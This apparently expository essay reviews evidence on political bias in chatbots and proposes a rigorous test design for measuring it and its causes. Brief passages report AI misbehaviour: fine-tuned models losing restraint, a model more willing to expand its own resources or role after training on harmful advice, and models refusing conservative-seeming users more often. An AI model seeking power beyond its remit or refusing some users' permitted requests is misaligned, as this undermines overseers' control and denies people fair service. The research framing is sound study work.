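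Some evidence suggests that political training can go badly wrong. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on right-coded or left-coded material and tested them with 85 prompts about hard-right views and 85 about hard-left ones. On the hard-right prompts, the original model scored 0.09, a version trained on right-coded economics scored 0.28, and one trained on right-coded material about music scored 0.65. But the right-coded economics also raised the score on the hard-left prompts, from 0.11 to 0.31, and left-coded economics raised it to 0.37. Narrow training in either direction seems to weaken a model's restraint. The experiment points to a risk of careless fine-tuning, but doesn't show what a carefully trained conservative assistant would be like.

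The survey by Stray and colleagues, in which 7,434 Americans rated answers to 20 questions of value, is better evidence that a lean isn't inevitable. GPT-5.4's default answers had an average approval score of 0.72 from people on the liberal side of each issue and 0.60 from people on the conservative side. When the researchers told the model to write a short paragraph for each side, the scores were 0.69 and 0.68. The survey measured approval rather than harm or honesty, but it is hard to see why two paragraphs about school vouchers would be less harmless or honest than GPT's usual answer.

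The default lean also depended on the issue. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the models' default answers were more popular with conservatives.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports a similar inconsistency in Switzerland. On general questions from a voting-advice website, 66 models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. On concrete referendum proposals, they agreed most with the Centre party and the centre-right FDP. If harmlessness required left-wing positions, it should require them on referendum proposals too.

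### Errors that favour each side

The claim about honesty is stronger on some subjects than others. A model that reports climate science accurately will contradict more people on the right than on the left. Hagendorff also cites Fulay and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on true and false statements score left-leaning statements higher overall, but those models scored right-leaning statements higher on the death penalty and taxation.

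A model can treat both sides alike even if one side spreads more falsehoods. Suppose users repeat 60 false claims from the right and 40 from the left. A model that corrects them all will correct the right more often, but its error rate is zero for both sides. A fair test should therefore measure the model's errors on claims from each side.

Just Facts, a research and educational institute, attempted this in 2026, partly to test Hagendorff's claim. Its president, James Agresti, describes the test in *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026). Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to elicit a falsehood from the left or the right. One is whether government funding per college student has risen or fallen since 2000. It has risen by 31% after inflation, but Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders said it had fallen, counting only state and local money. Another is whether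 the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as Trump has said. It ranked fifth of 36 countries in 2020.

| Chatbot | Correct when the falsehood came from the left | Correct when it came from the right |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 75% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 73% |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers are possible only if 67 questions were about the left's falsehoods and 33 about the right's. Percentages adjust for these unequal numbers, but ChatGPT's 94% reflects just two wrong answers, and the two scores of 91% reflect three each.

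Just Facts wrote the questions, decided which answers were correct and scored the results itself. It settled its plan before the test, after comments from three people with doctorates, and published the questions and replies. Four outside reviewers responded favourably. These precautions make it harder to change the method after seeing the results, but they don't prevent a researcher from writing harder questions about one side's falsehoods. Agresti describes no attempt to match the two sets of questions for difficulty. Many of the questions were already online in Just Facts' own collection.

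The correct answer to a precisely worded question can still give a misleading impression. One question asks what share of households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The answer is less than 1%, and all four chatbots chose it. A user who asked how common child hunger is might need a different figure, such as the share of families who struggled to afford food at some point in the year.

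The scorer's judgement also matters. One follow-up question asked about deaths in the main COVID-19 vaccine trials, where about 0.1% of people died in each of the vaccine and placebo groups and the difference was not statistically significant. Claude said the death rate was higher in the vaccine group, but added that later real-world evidence had overwhelmingly reversed the finding. Agresti counted that addition as a left-leaning falsehood because he ranks randomised trials above later observational data. But trials with so few deaths can't show whether a vaccine saves lives overall, so a scorer who gave more weight to the later data might have accepted most of what Claude said.

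A larger study by Forum AI asked the same four companies' chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found leans in the same directions. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, and nearly 52% of Grok's did. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave biased answers, the bias was towards the left, while Grok's was mainly towards the right. The study measured bias and factual error separately, so it does not confirm Just Facts' error rates. But if Just Facts scored ChatGPT correctly, some of ChatGPT's lean is factual error, and making it more honest would move it to the right.

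### Three kinds of dispute

Accepting that people are warming the climate doesn't commit anyone to a carbon tax. A person could prefer nuclear power, or think the tax would cost poor families too much. Hagendorff's argument passes too quickly from facts to policies, and what honesty requires depends on the kind of dispute:

| Kind of dispute | Example | Accuracy requires | Even-handedness requires |
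|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | whether human activity is warming the climate | stating the answer plainly | correcting both sides' falsehoods by the same standard |
| Contested evidence | how a higher minimum wage affects employment | giving the range of findings and how strong they are | choosing studies for their quality, whatever they conclude |
| Conflict of values | whether abortion should be legal | getting the law, medicine and polling right | presenting each side's best arguments with equal care |

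Truth and neutrality conflict most on settled facts, since a true answer may never win equal approval if many people on one side reject it. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, considers a user who thinks the earth is flat. A chatbot shouldn't hedge about the earth's shape with everyone, but Stray would have it include the best flat-earth arguments when answering this user, hoping the user will find the case for a round earth more convincing. That may be a good way to persuade someone, but people with false beliefs would then see more arguments for those beliefs than anyone else would.

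When the evidence is contested, an honest summary already includes findings that support each side. Honesty and neutrality conflict only if neutrality means giving each side equal space and one side's studies are weaker. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) avoids this conflict by defining a neutral article as one that covers significant views in proportion, does not exaggerate fringe views and does not state seriously contested claims as facts.

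Accuracy can't settle a conflict of values, so a chatbot that gives only one side's arguments about abortion has an unjustified slant, even if each argument is factually correct. The federal order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, are compatible on such questions. They would conflict only if an agency demanded balance on a settled fact.

People disagree about whether a given dispute is over facts or values. One participant in the survey by Stray and colleagues objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because there were "not two sides of this coin". The question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide involves disputed facts, a legal definition and moral judgement. A model has to separate these parts before answering, and it could favour one side by treating that side's values as settled facts.

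### Is neutrality possible?

Hagendorff thinks neutrality is neither feasible nor desirable, because real neutrality would mean "moral relativism or indifference to harm". *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* takes a milder position. It argues that moderate views are also political positions, that silence favours whichever side is stronger, and that neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance. Neutrality is also technically difficult because people's biases enter through the training data. A model's answers also vary by chance, so even one that is balanced on average will sometimes give a slanted answer.

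The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures and aims from neutral effects, and considered neutral effects impossible, according to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025). Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* builds on Raz's idea with eight approximations:

- **In a single answer:** refuse, sidestep the question, present all reasonable views, or label the answer's bias.
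- **In a whole system:** give every user much the same answer, match each user's politics, or disclose the system's bias.
- **Across the market:** offer a variety of models with different leanings.

Each approximation has drawbacks. In an evaluation of nine models on 7,314 political queries, refusals scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness. Presenting all reasonable views was fair but could overload the reader. Some approximations also conflict, since a system can't both give everyone the same answer and match each user's politics.

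Stray objects that this debate sets the wrong standard. Neutrality concerns how a system treats people whose values differ, so it doesn't require AI systems to be free of values, which they can't and shouldn't be. It rests on the equal dignity of those people rather than the equal merit of their views. A chatbot could decline to take a side on abortion and still refuse to help someone harass a clinic's patients, which answers Hagendorff's charge of indifference to harm. This kind of neutrality also seems achievable to a useful degree, since on each of the 20 issues Stray and colleagues tested, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

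Supporters of the impossibility view can reply that equal approval is also a political choice. Someone has to decide which groups count as sides, and the standard assumes that opponents deserve an equal hearing, which not everyone accepts. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one written from their own side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

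## How to design a fair test

An experiment can show whether a chatbot leans politically by a stated standard of neutrality, and what made it lean, but it can't settle which standard is right. Nobody has run all of the design proposed below, though researchers have published most of its parts.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Arguments about chatbots' politics often run together four claims, which need different evidence:

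| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The answers lean | answers scored against a stated reference point |
| Preference fine-tuning added the lean | the same model scored just before and just after that stage |
| The raters' politics caused it | copies of one model trained on different raters' judgements of the same answers, and information about who the company's raters were |
| Someone intended it | instructions, principles, messages or training records that ask for the slant |

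A left-leaning score supports only the first claim. A later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, if a manager wrote a slant into the system prompt, the first and last claims would be true and the other two false.

A chatbot's output can't establish whether the company intended a political slant, since an accidental slant can look the same as a deliberate one. Company documents can show what the company wanted, as xAI's guidance to its tutors did, but not whether the model changed.

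### Choosing the reference point in advance

If judges score each answer from -1 (favours the left) to 1 (favours the right), researchers should decide what counts as zero before seeing any answers, because that choice can determine the result.

One option is to measure a model's political position relative to voters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used 46 questions from a 2022 survey of Americans to place voters and models on a single scale. Strong Democrats averaged about -3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The most liberal models, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat, while the most conservative models were close to the average weak Democrat. This method still requires a definition of the centre, because the midpoint between the strong Democrat and strong Republican averages is +0.6, not zero.

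For questions of value, equal treatment of both sides is a reasonable main standard, because it doesn't change with each election. Researchers should also report how far the model's answers are from voters' views and how much readers on each side approve of them. If a model leans left by all three standards, a critic's case is much stronger than if it leans left by only one.

A fair test should also score random answers. Pikuliak re-examined a study that compared Claude's survey answers with public opinion around the world. A hypothetical model that gave every option the same probability matched the average country about as closely as Claude did (0.664 versus 0.659, where 1 is a perfect match). Without that baseline, a reader could easily mistake a middling similarity score for a political affinity.

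The reference point matters much less for claims about causes, because moving the zero point shifts the score of every version of a model by the same amount. People who disagree about what counts as neutral can therefore still agree on whether training moved a model to the left.

### Training copies on different panels' ratings

The central experiment starts with one model that has been through SFT but not preference fine-tuning. Researchers could use OLMo 3, which has a public release of that version, and a company could use its own model. The researchers collect 10,000 prompts, some political and some not, with two answers to each. Three panels then judge every pair: one of people on the left, one of people on the right, and one that represents the adult population. The researchers use the same settings to train three copies of the model, one on each panel's choices.

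Parts of this design already exist. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, but did not measure the models' politics. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) describes models trained on Republicans', Democrats' and independents' labels for online comments about LGBTQ+ news. The models agreed with each other more than the raters had, but some of the raters' political differences remained. These models labeled comments and did not write answers. Gaebler and colleagues kept the prompts, candidate answers and training the same and changed only the reward, though they set the political part of the reward by hand.

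Each pair needs several raters from each panel, because people with the same politics often disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. With five raters from each of the three panels, 10,000 pairs would need 150,000 judgements. That is fewer than the 180,126 evaluations Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected for their survey of perceived slant.

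The panels should also match in sex, age, race and education. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. If the right-wing panel had more men, a gap between the copies could reflect sex as well as politics.

A fourth copy, trained on the same pairs with a coin toss deciding each preference, would show what the training does when nobody's preferences are involved. Suppose the results are:

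| Version | Lean |
|---|---|
| Starting model | -0.10 |
| Coin-toss copy | -0.12 |
| Left panel's copy | -0.32 |
| Representative panel's copy | -0.26 |
| Right panel's copy | -0.18 |

The gap between the left and right panels' copies estimates the effect of the raters' politics:

$$-0.32 - (-0.18) = -0.14$$

The shift that the two copies share estimates the effect of everything else about the procedure. It is their average minus the starting model's score:

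$$\frac{-0.32 + (-0.18)}{2} - (-0.10) = -0.15$$

In this example, preference fine-tuning moved the model left even when conservatives did all the rating. Critics would be right to blame preference fine-tuning, but replacing the left-wing raters with right-wing ones would remove less than two-thirds of the added lean. The coin-toss copy moved by only 0.02, so most of the shared shift came from preferences the two panels have in common. For example, both panels might like thorough answers, and the more thorough answers in the collection might happen to lean left.

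*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why a control copy matters. Kaplan trained models on harmful medical advice and compared them with a copy trained on correct advice. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the unmodified version refused 87% of harmful requests and the copy trained on correct advice refused 79%. With only 35 requests, the difference could be chance. If the drop was real, a researcher who compared only with the unmodified model would have attributed to the harmful advice a drop that any fine-tuning might cause.

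A company could add a copy trained on its own raters' choices. A score near -0.26 would suggest that its raters' preferences had about the same effect as ordinary adults' preferences. A score of -0.45, further left than even the left panel's copy, would suggest a cause other than the raters' politics, such as their instructions. The company could test this by giving half of each panel the instructions its raters receive and asking the other half simply to pick the better answer.

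The gap may also include indirect effects. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the reward for helpfulness, some models' answers became more liberal. Two panels that differed only in how much they valued helpfulness could therefore produce copies with different politics. Publishing the panels' choices on nonpolitical prompts would help show whether this had happened.

Each panel's copy of the model needs at least three training runs from different random starting points. The whole experiment also needs a second penalty weight, because a low weight can turn a narrow majority among raters into a large majority in the model's answers. It needs a second starting model too, because Elle found that how closely reward models matched people's opinions depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group she compared it with.

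### Asking for ordinary answers

The test should use open-ended requests to avoid the known faults of forced-choice quizzes. For each issue, researchers would write a neutral question and mirrored requests for help, such as a letter to a senator for a higher minimum wage and one against it. Each request needs many phrasings, taken from real conversations where possible. Faulborn and colleagues likewise recommend free-text answers, varied prompts and items from validated surveys. A person also has to check the variations for errors. When Faulborn and colleagues had GPT-4 reword and reverse their political statements, it got two of the 178 wrong.

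The prompts in the main test should reveal nothing about the user, because models adapt to their audience. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), every model in the analysis gave different ratings when the prompt included a liberal biography than when it included a conservative one, with gaps of 0.83 to 1.48 points. A second round with prompts that state the user's politics would show whether the model adapts equally to liberals and conservatives.

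A fair test should score refusals separately from the content of answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts with biographies in that study, and non-responses were more common when the user seemed conservative. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 conservative requests and 5 of the 100 matching liberal ones, but writes equally good answers to the rest. A researcher who drops every pair with a refusal will find no lean. The two-stage method of Wachter and colleagues prevents this mistake by estimating avoidance first and then the lean of the remaining answers.

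Factual questions also belong in a separate part of the test, scored by how often the chatbot accepts each side's falsehoods, so that correcting a popular myth doesn't count as a political lean.

The model's settings can matter as much as the prompts. Many models can reason before they answer, and users or businesses can often turn this off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on data in which 75% of the medical advice was harmful, then tested whether it would decline chances to expand its own resources or role. With reasoning on, it declined about 1 percentage point less often than the control copy, which could be chance. With reasoning off, it declined 30 points less often. Nobody knows whether reasoning can hide a political lean in the same way, so a fair test would try both settings.

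### Choosing the judges

Readers from both parties should score the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. They can't read every answer in a test this large, so language models would have to score most of them, and people would check a sample from every issue.

Two studies seem to disagree about how much the choice of judge matters. Kaplan found that the judging model accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that on a set of safety questions, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, and judges' disagreements about particular items accounted for another 17%.

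Kaplan had one judge score the same replies twice and compared versions of the same model, so the judge's general strictness cancelled out. Messing compared scores from different judges, so differences in their strictness remained. One judge may therefore be enough to measure the gap between the left and right panels' copies, unless that judge misses the kind of change that separates them. Measuring how far a chatbot is from neutral requires several judges.

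A fair test doesn't need every possible combination of judges and prompts. In Messing's safety example, using three judges and three versions of the judging prompt cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judge and prompt. A far larger design, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only another 5%. A small pilot study would show where extra money would help most.

### Counting issues, not answers

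A test with 3,000 answers sounds precise, but its precision depends mainly on how many issues it covers. Suppose there are 30 issues, with 100 answers on each. The model's true lean varies between issues with a standard deviation of 0.4, and its answers on any one issue vary with a standard deviation of 0.8. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample of all those a researcher could have asked. On that approach, the standard error of the average lean is

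$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2}{30} + \frac{0.8^2}{30 \times 100}} = \sqrt{0.00533 + 0.00021} \approx 0.074$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.15. A model that scored -0.12 might have no lean.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term, which depends on the number of issues. Treating the 3,000 answers as independent would understate the margin as 0.03. Collecting 1,000 answers per issue instead of 100 would barely reduce the real margin, from 0.146 to 0.143. Spreading the same 3,000 answers over 60 issues, with 50 answers each, would cut it to about 0.10.

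Rephrasing a question doesn't add a new issue to the test. Kaplan had a language model write six versions of most questions, but treated each group of six as one unit in the statistics. Miller found that ignoring such groups can produce a standard error less than a third of the correct size.

Comparing two models on the same issues is much more precise, because an issue that draws left-leaning answers from one copy will usually do the same with the other. Suppose the true difference between the copies varies between issues with a standard deviation of only 0.15. The standard error of the average difference is then

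$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2/100}{30}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0225 + 0.0128}{30}} \approx 0.034$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the variation in both copies' answers. The margin is now about 0.07, compared with 0.21 if each copy had answered questions about a different set of 30 issues. The gap of 0.14 in the invented experiment would be well above this margin, but the coin-toss copy's shift of 0.02 would be below it.

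These margins of error leave out differences between judges and between training runs, so the real margins would be wider. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than standard errors that included the choice of judge and prompt.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to reduce noise. A model that picks the left-wing option 60% of the time at its normal setting would pick it every time with the randomness removed, so the measured lean would be far too large.

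### Deciding what counts as no lean

Failing to find a lean is not evidence of neutrality, because a small enough test can miss even a large one. Before collecting data, researchers should choose a range that counts as "no meaningful lean", such as -0.1 to 0.1. They can claim neutrality only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the lean falls inside that range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method is equivalent to running two tests at the 5% level, one at each end of the range.

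With the standard error of 0.034 for comparing two copies, the interval extends about 0.06 either side of the estimate:

| Estimated gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| -0.02 | -0.08 to 0.04 | no meaningful difference |
| -0.05 | -0.11 to 0.01 | undecided |
| -0.14 | -0.20 to -0.08 | a real difference, possibly too small to matter |
| -0.20 | -0.26 to -0.14 | a meaningful difference |

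Showing that a single chatbot is neutral is harder. With a standard error of 0.074, the interval extends 0.12 either side of the estimate, so it can't fit inside the neutral range even if the estimate is exactly zero. On the same assumptions, a test would need about 140 issues to give a truly neutral chatbot an 80% chance of passing. A test of 30 issues is therefore too small to support a company's claim that its model is neutral.

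The range should be based on what readers notice. In a pilot study, people from both parties could compare answers whose lean differed by known amounts, and the researchers could set the limit at the smallest difference that most participants noticed. They must set it before the main test. Kaplan follows good practice by reporting how large an undetected shift could be, but did not fix the reference ranges before measuring.

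A chatbot can lean left or right on individual issues even if its average score is inside the range. One that scored 0.3 on taxes and -0.3 on abortion would average zero. In an early run of Kaplan's experiment, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had shifted clearly. The researchers should therefore also publish results for groups of related issues, and choose the groups in advance.

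### Getting opponents to agree on the test

Preregistration means publishing the questions, scoring rules and analysis before collecting data. It prevents researchers from changing the test after they see the results, but they can still preregister a slanted one. *Keep your enemies close* argues that open-science rules in general don't stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect their own theories, and it recommends adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together. A presentation published by the American Society for Nutrition (2022) lists the main commitments: the opponents agree on fair methods, state in advance what would prove them wrong, and publish whatever they find.

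A conservative critic might agree to stop blaming raters' politics for a model's lean if the copies trained on the left and right panels' ratings were equivalent. A defender of the company might agree to accept that explanation if those two copies differed meaningfully and the copy trained on the company's own ratings was close to the left panel's.

The two sides may not agree on every issue to include. Each could choose ten, and they could choose another ten together, with separate results for each set so that readers can see whether the lean appears only on the issues the critics chose. Both sides should also approve the wording. A practical way to do this would be to follow Wachter and colleagues, who had eight experts and peers mark each statement as valid, in need of rephrasing or unsuitable.

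Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, partly because agreeing on methods took so long. Serious conflicts were rare, and most scholars thought the results were high quality. One team avoided disputes over the analysis by leaving it to a neutral coauthor. Few participants abandoned their original theory, but many better understood when each side was right. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, since everyone who responded had finished or nearly finished a project.

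Earlier collaborations have covered politically sensitive questions, including whether conservatives think more rigidly and whether reminders about accuracy work equally well on supporters of both parties. Chatbots' politics should be no harder to study this way, except that one side of the dispute may be a company with a commercial interest in the result.

The agreement should therefore require the company to report every run. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on a public chatbot ranking before launch and published only the top score. Selective reporting could also make a chatbot look more neutral. If a company ran the 30-issue test 27 times on a left-leaning model, with new issues each time, and published only the most flattering result, it could expect to shift the score about 0.15 to the right. Critics could exaggerate the model's lean by publishing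 only the most left-leaning result.

### What outsiders can test now

Most companies don't release earlier versions of their models, but outsiders can still test the first claim, that the answers lean politically, because this only requires sending requests and scoring the replies. They can also vary the system prompt and, on many models, the reasoning setting. This might show that some of the lean comes from instructions rather than training.

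Repeating the test over time can show when a model changed, though not why. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in the developer interface, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Outsiders should record the date of every test and repeat some of the questions on the same day to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

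Outsiders can also run the panel experiment on an open model. That would show how strongly raters' politics can affect a chatbot under realistic conditions. A very small gap would make the critics' explanation less plausible for commercial models too. But the experiment can't show what happened at OpenAI or Google, whose raters, instructions and starting models are different.

A weaker option is to ask left-wing and right-wing panels to choose between pairs of the commercial chatbot's answers. If the left-wing panel prefers the answers the chatbot gives most often, that would be equally consistent with left-leaning raters and left-leaning web text, so this test can't separate the second and third claims from other explanations.

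### What companies would need to disclose

Outsiders can't close these gaps with better statistics. They need information that only the companies have:

| Disclosure | What outsiders could then check |
|---|---|
| The model before and after preference fine-tuning | whether that stage added a lean |
| The pairs of answers and the raters' choices, at least for political prompts | whether the preferred answers lean further than the rejected ones |
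| Raters' countries, backgrounds and political views, and how the company selected them | whether the raters differ from the public |
| Instructions to raters, with earlier versions | whether a rule asks for a slant or tends to produce one |
| Written principles, and the name and prompts of any judging model | whether AI feedback favours one side |
| Training settings, including the penalty weight | how far training could have enlarged a small preference |
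| System prompts and a dated record of model changes | whether a lean comes from training or from later instructions |
| Results of every political test, including those on unreleased versions | whether the company published only its best scores |

Raters' political views are sensitive, so a company should collect them anonymously and publish only totals. The company may also have good reason not to release an early version of a model, since it could lack some of the finished model's safeguards. An independent auditor could then run the agreed test on the company's computers and publish the scores.

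Federal buyers can already request some of this. The White House budget office lets them ask for bias evaluations and system prompts, but its list includes nothing about raters. The most useful addition would be access to the model versions from immediately before and after preference fine-tuning. An auditor could use them to test the second claim in a few days without seeing any rater's personal details. Testing the third claim would still require the raters' choices and a new round of training.
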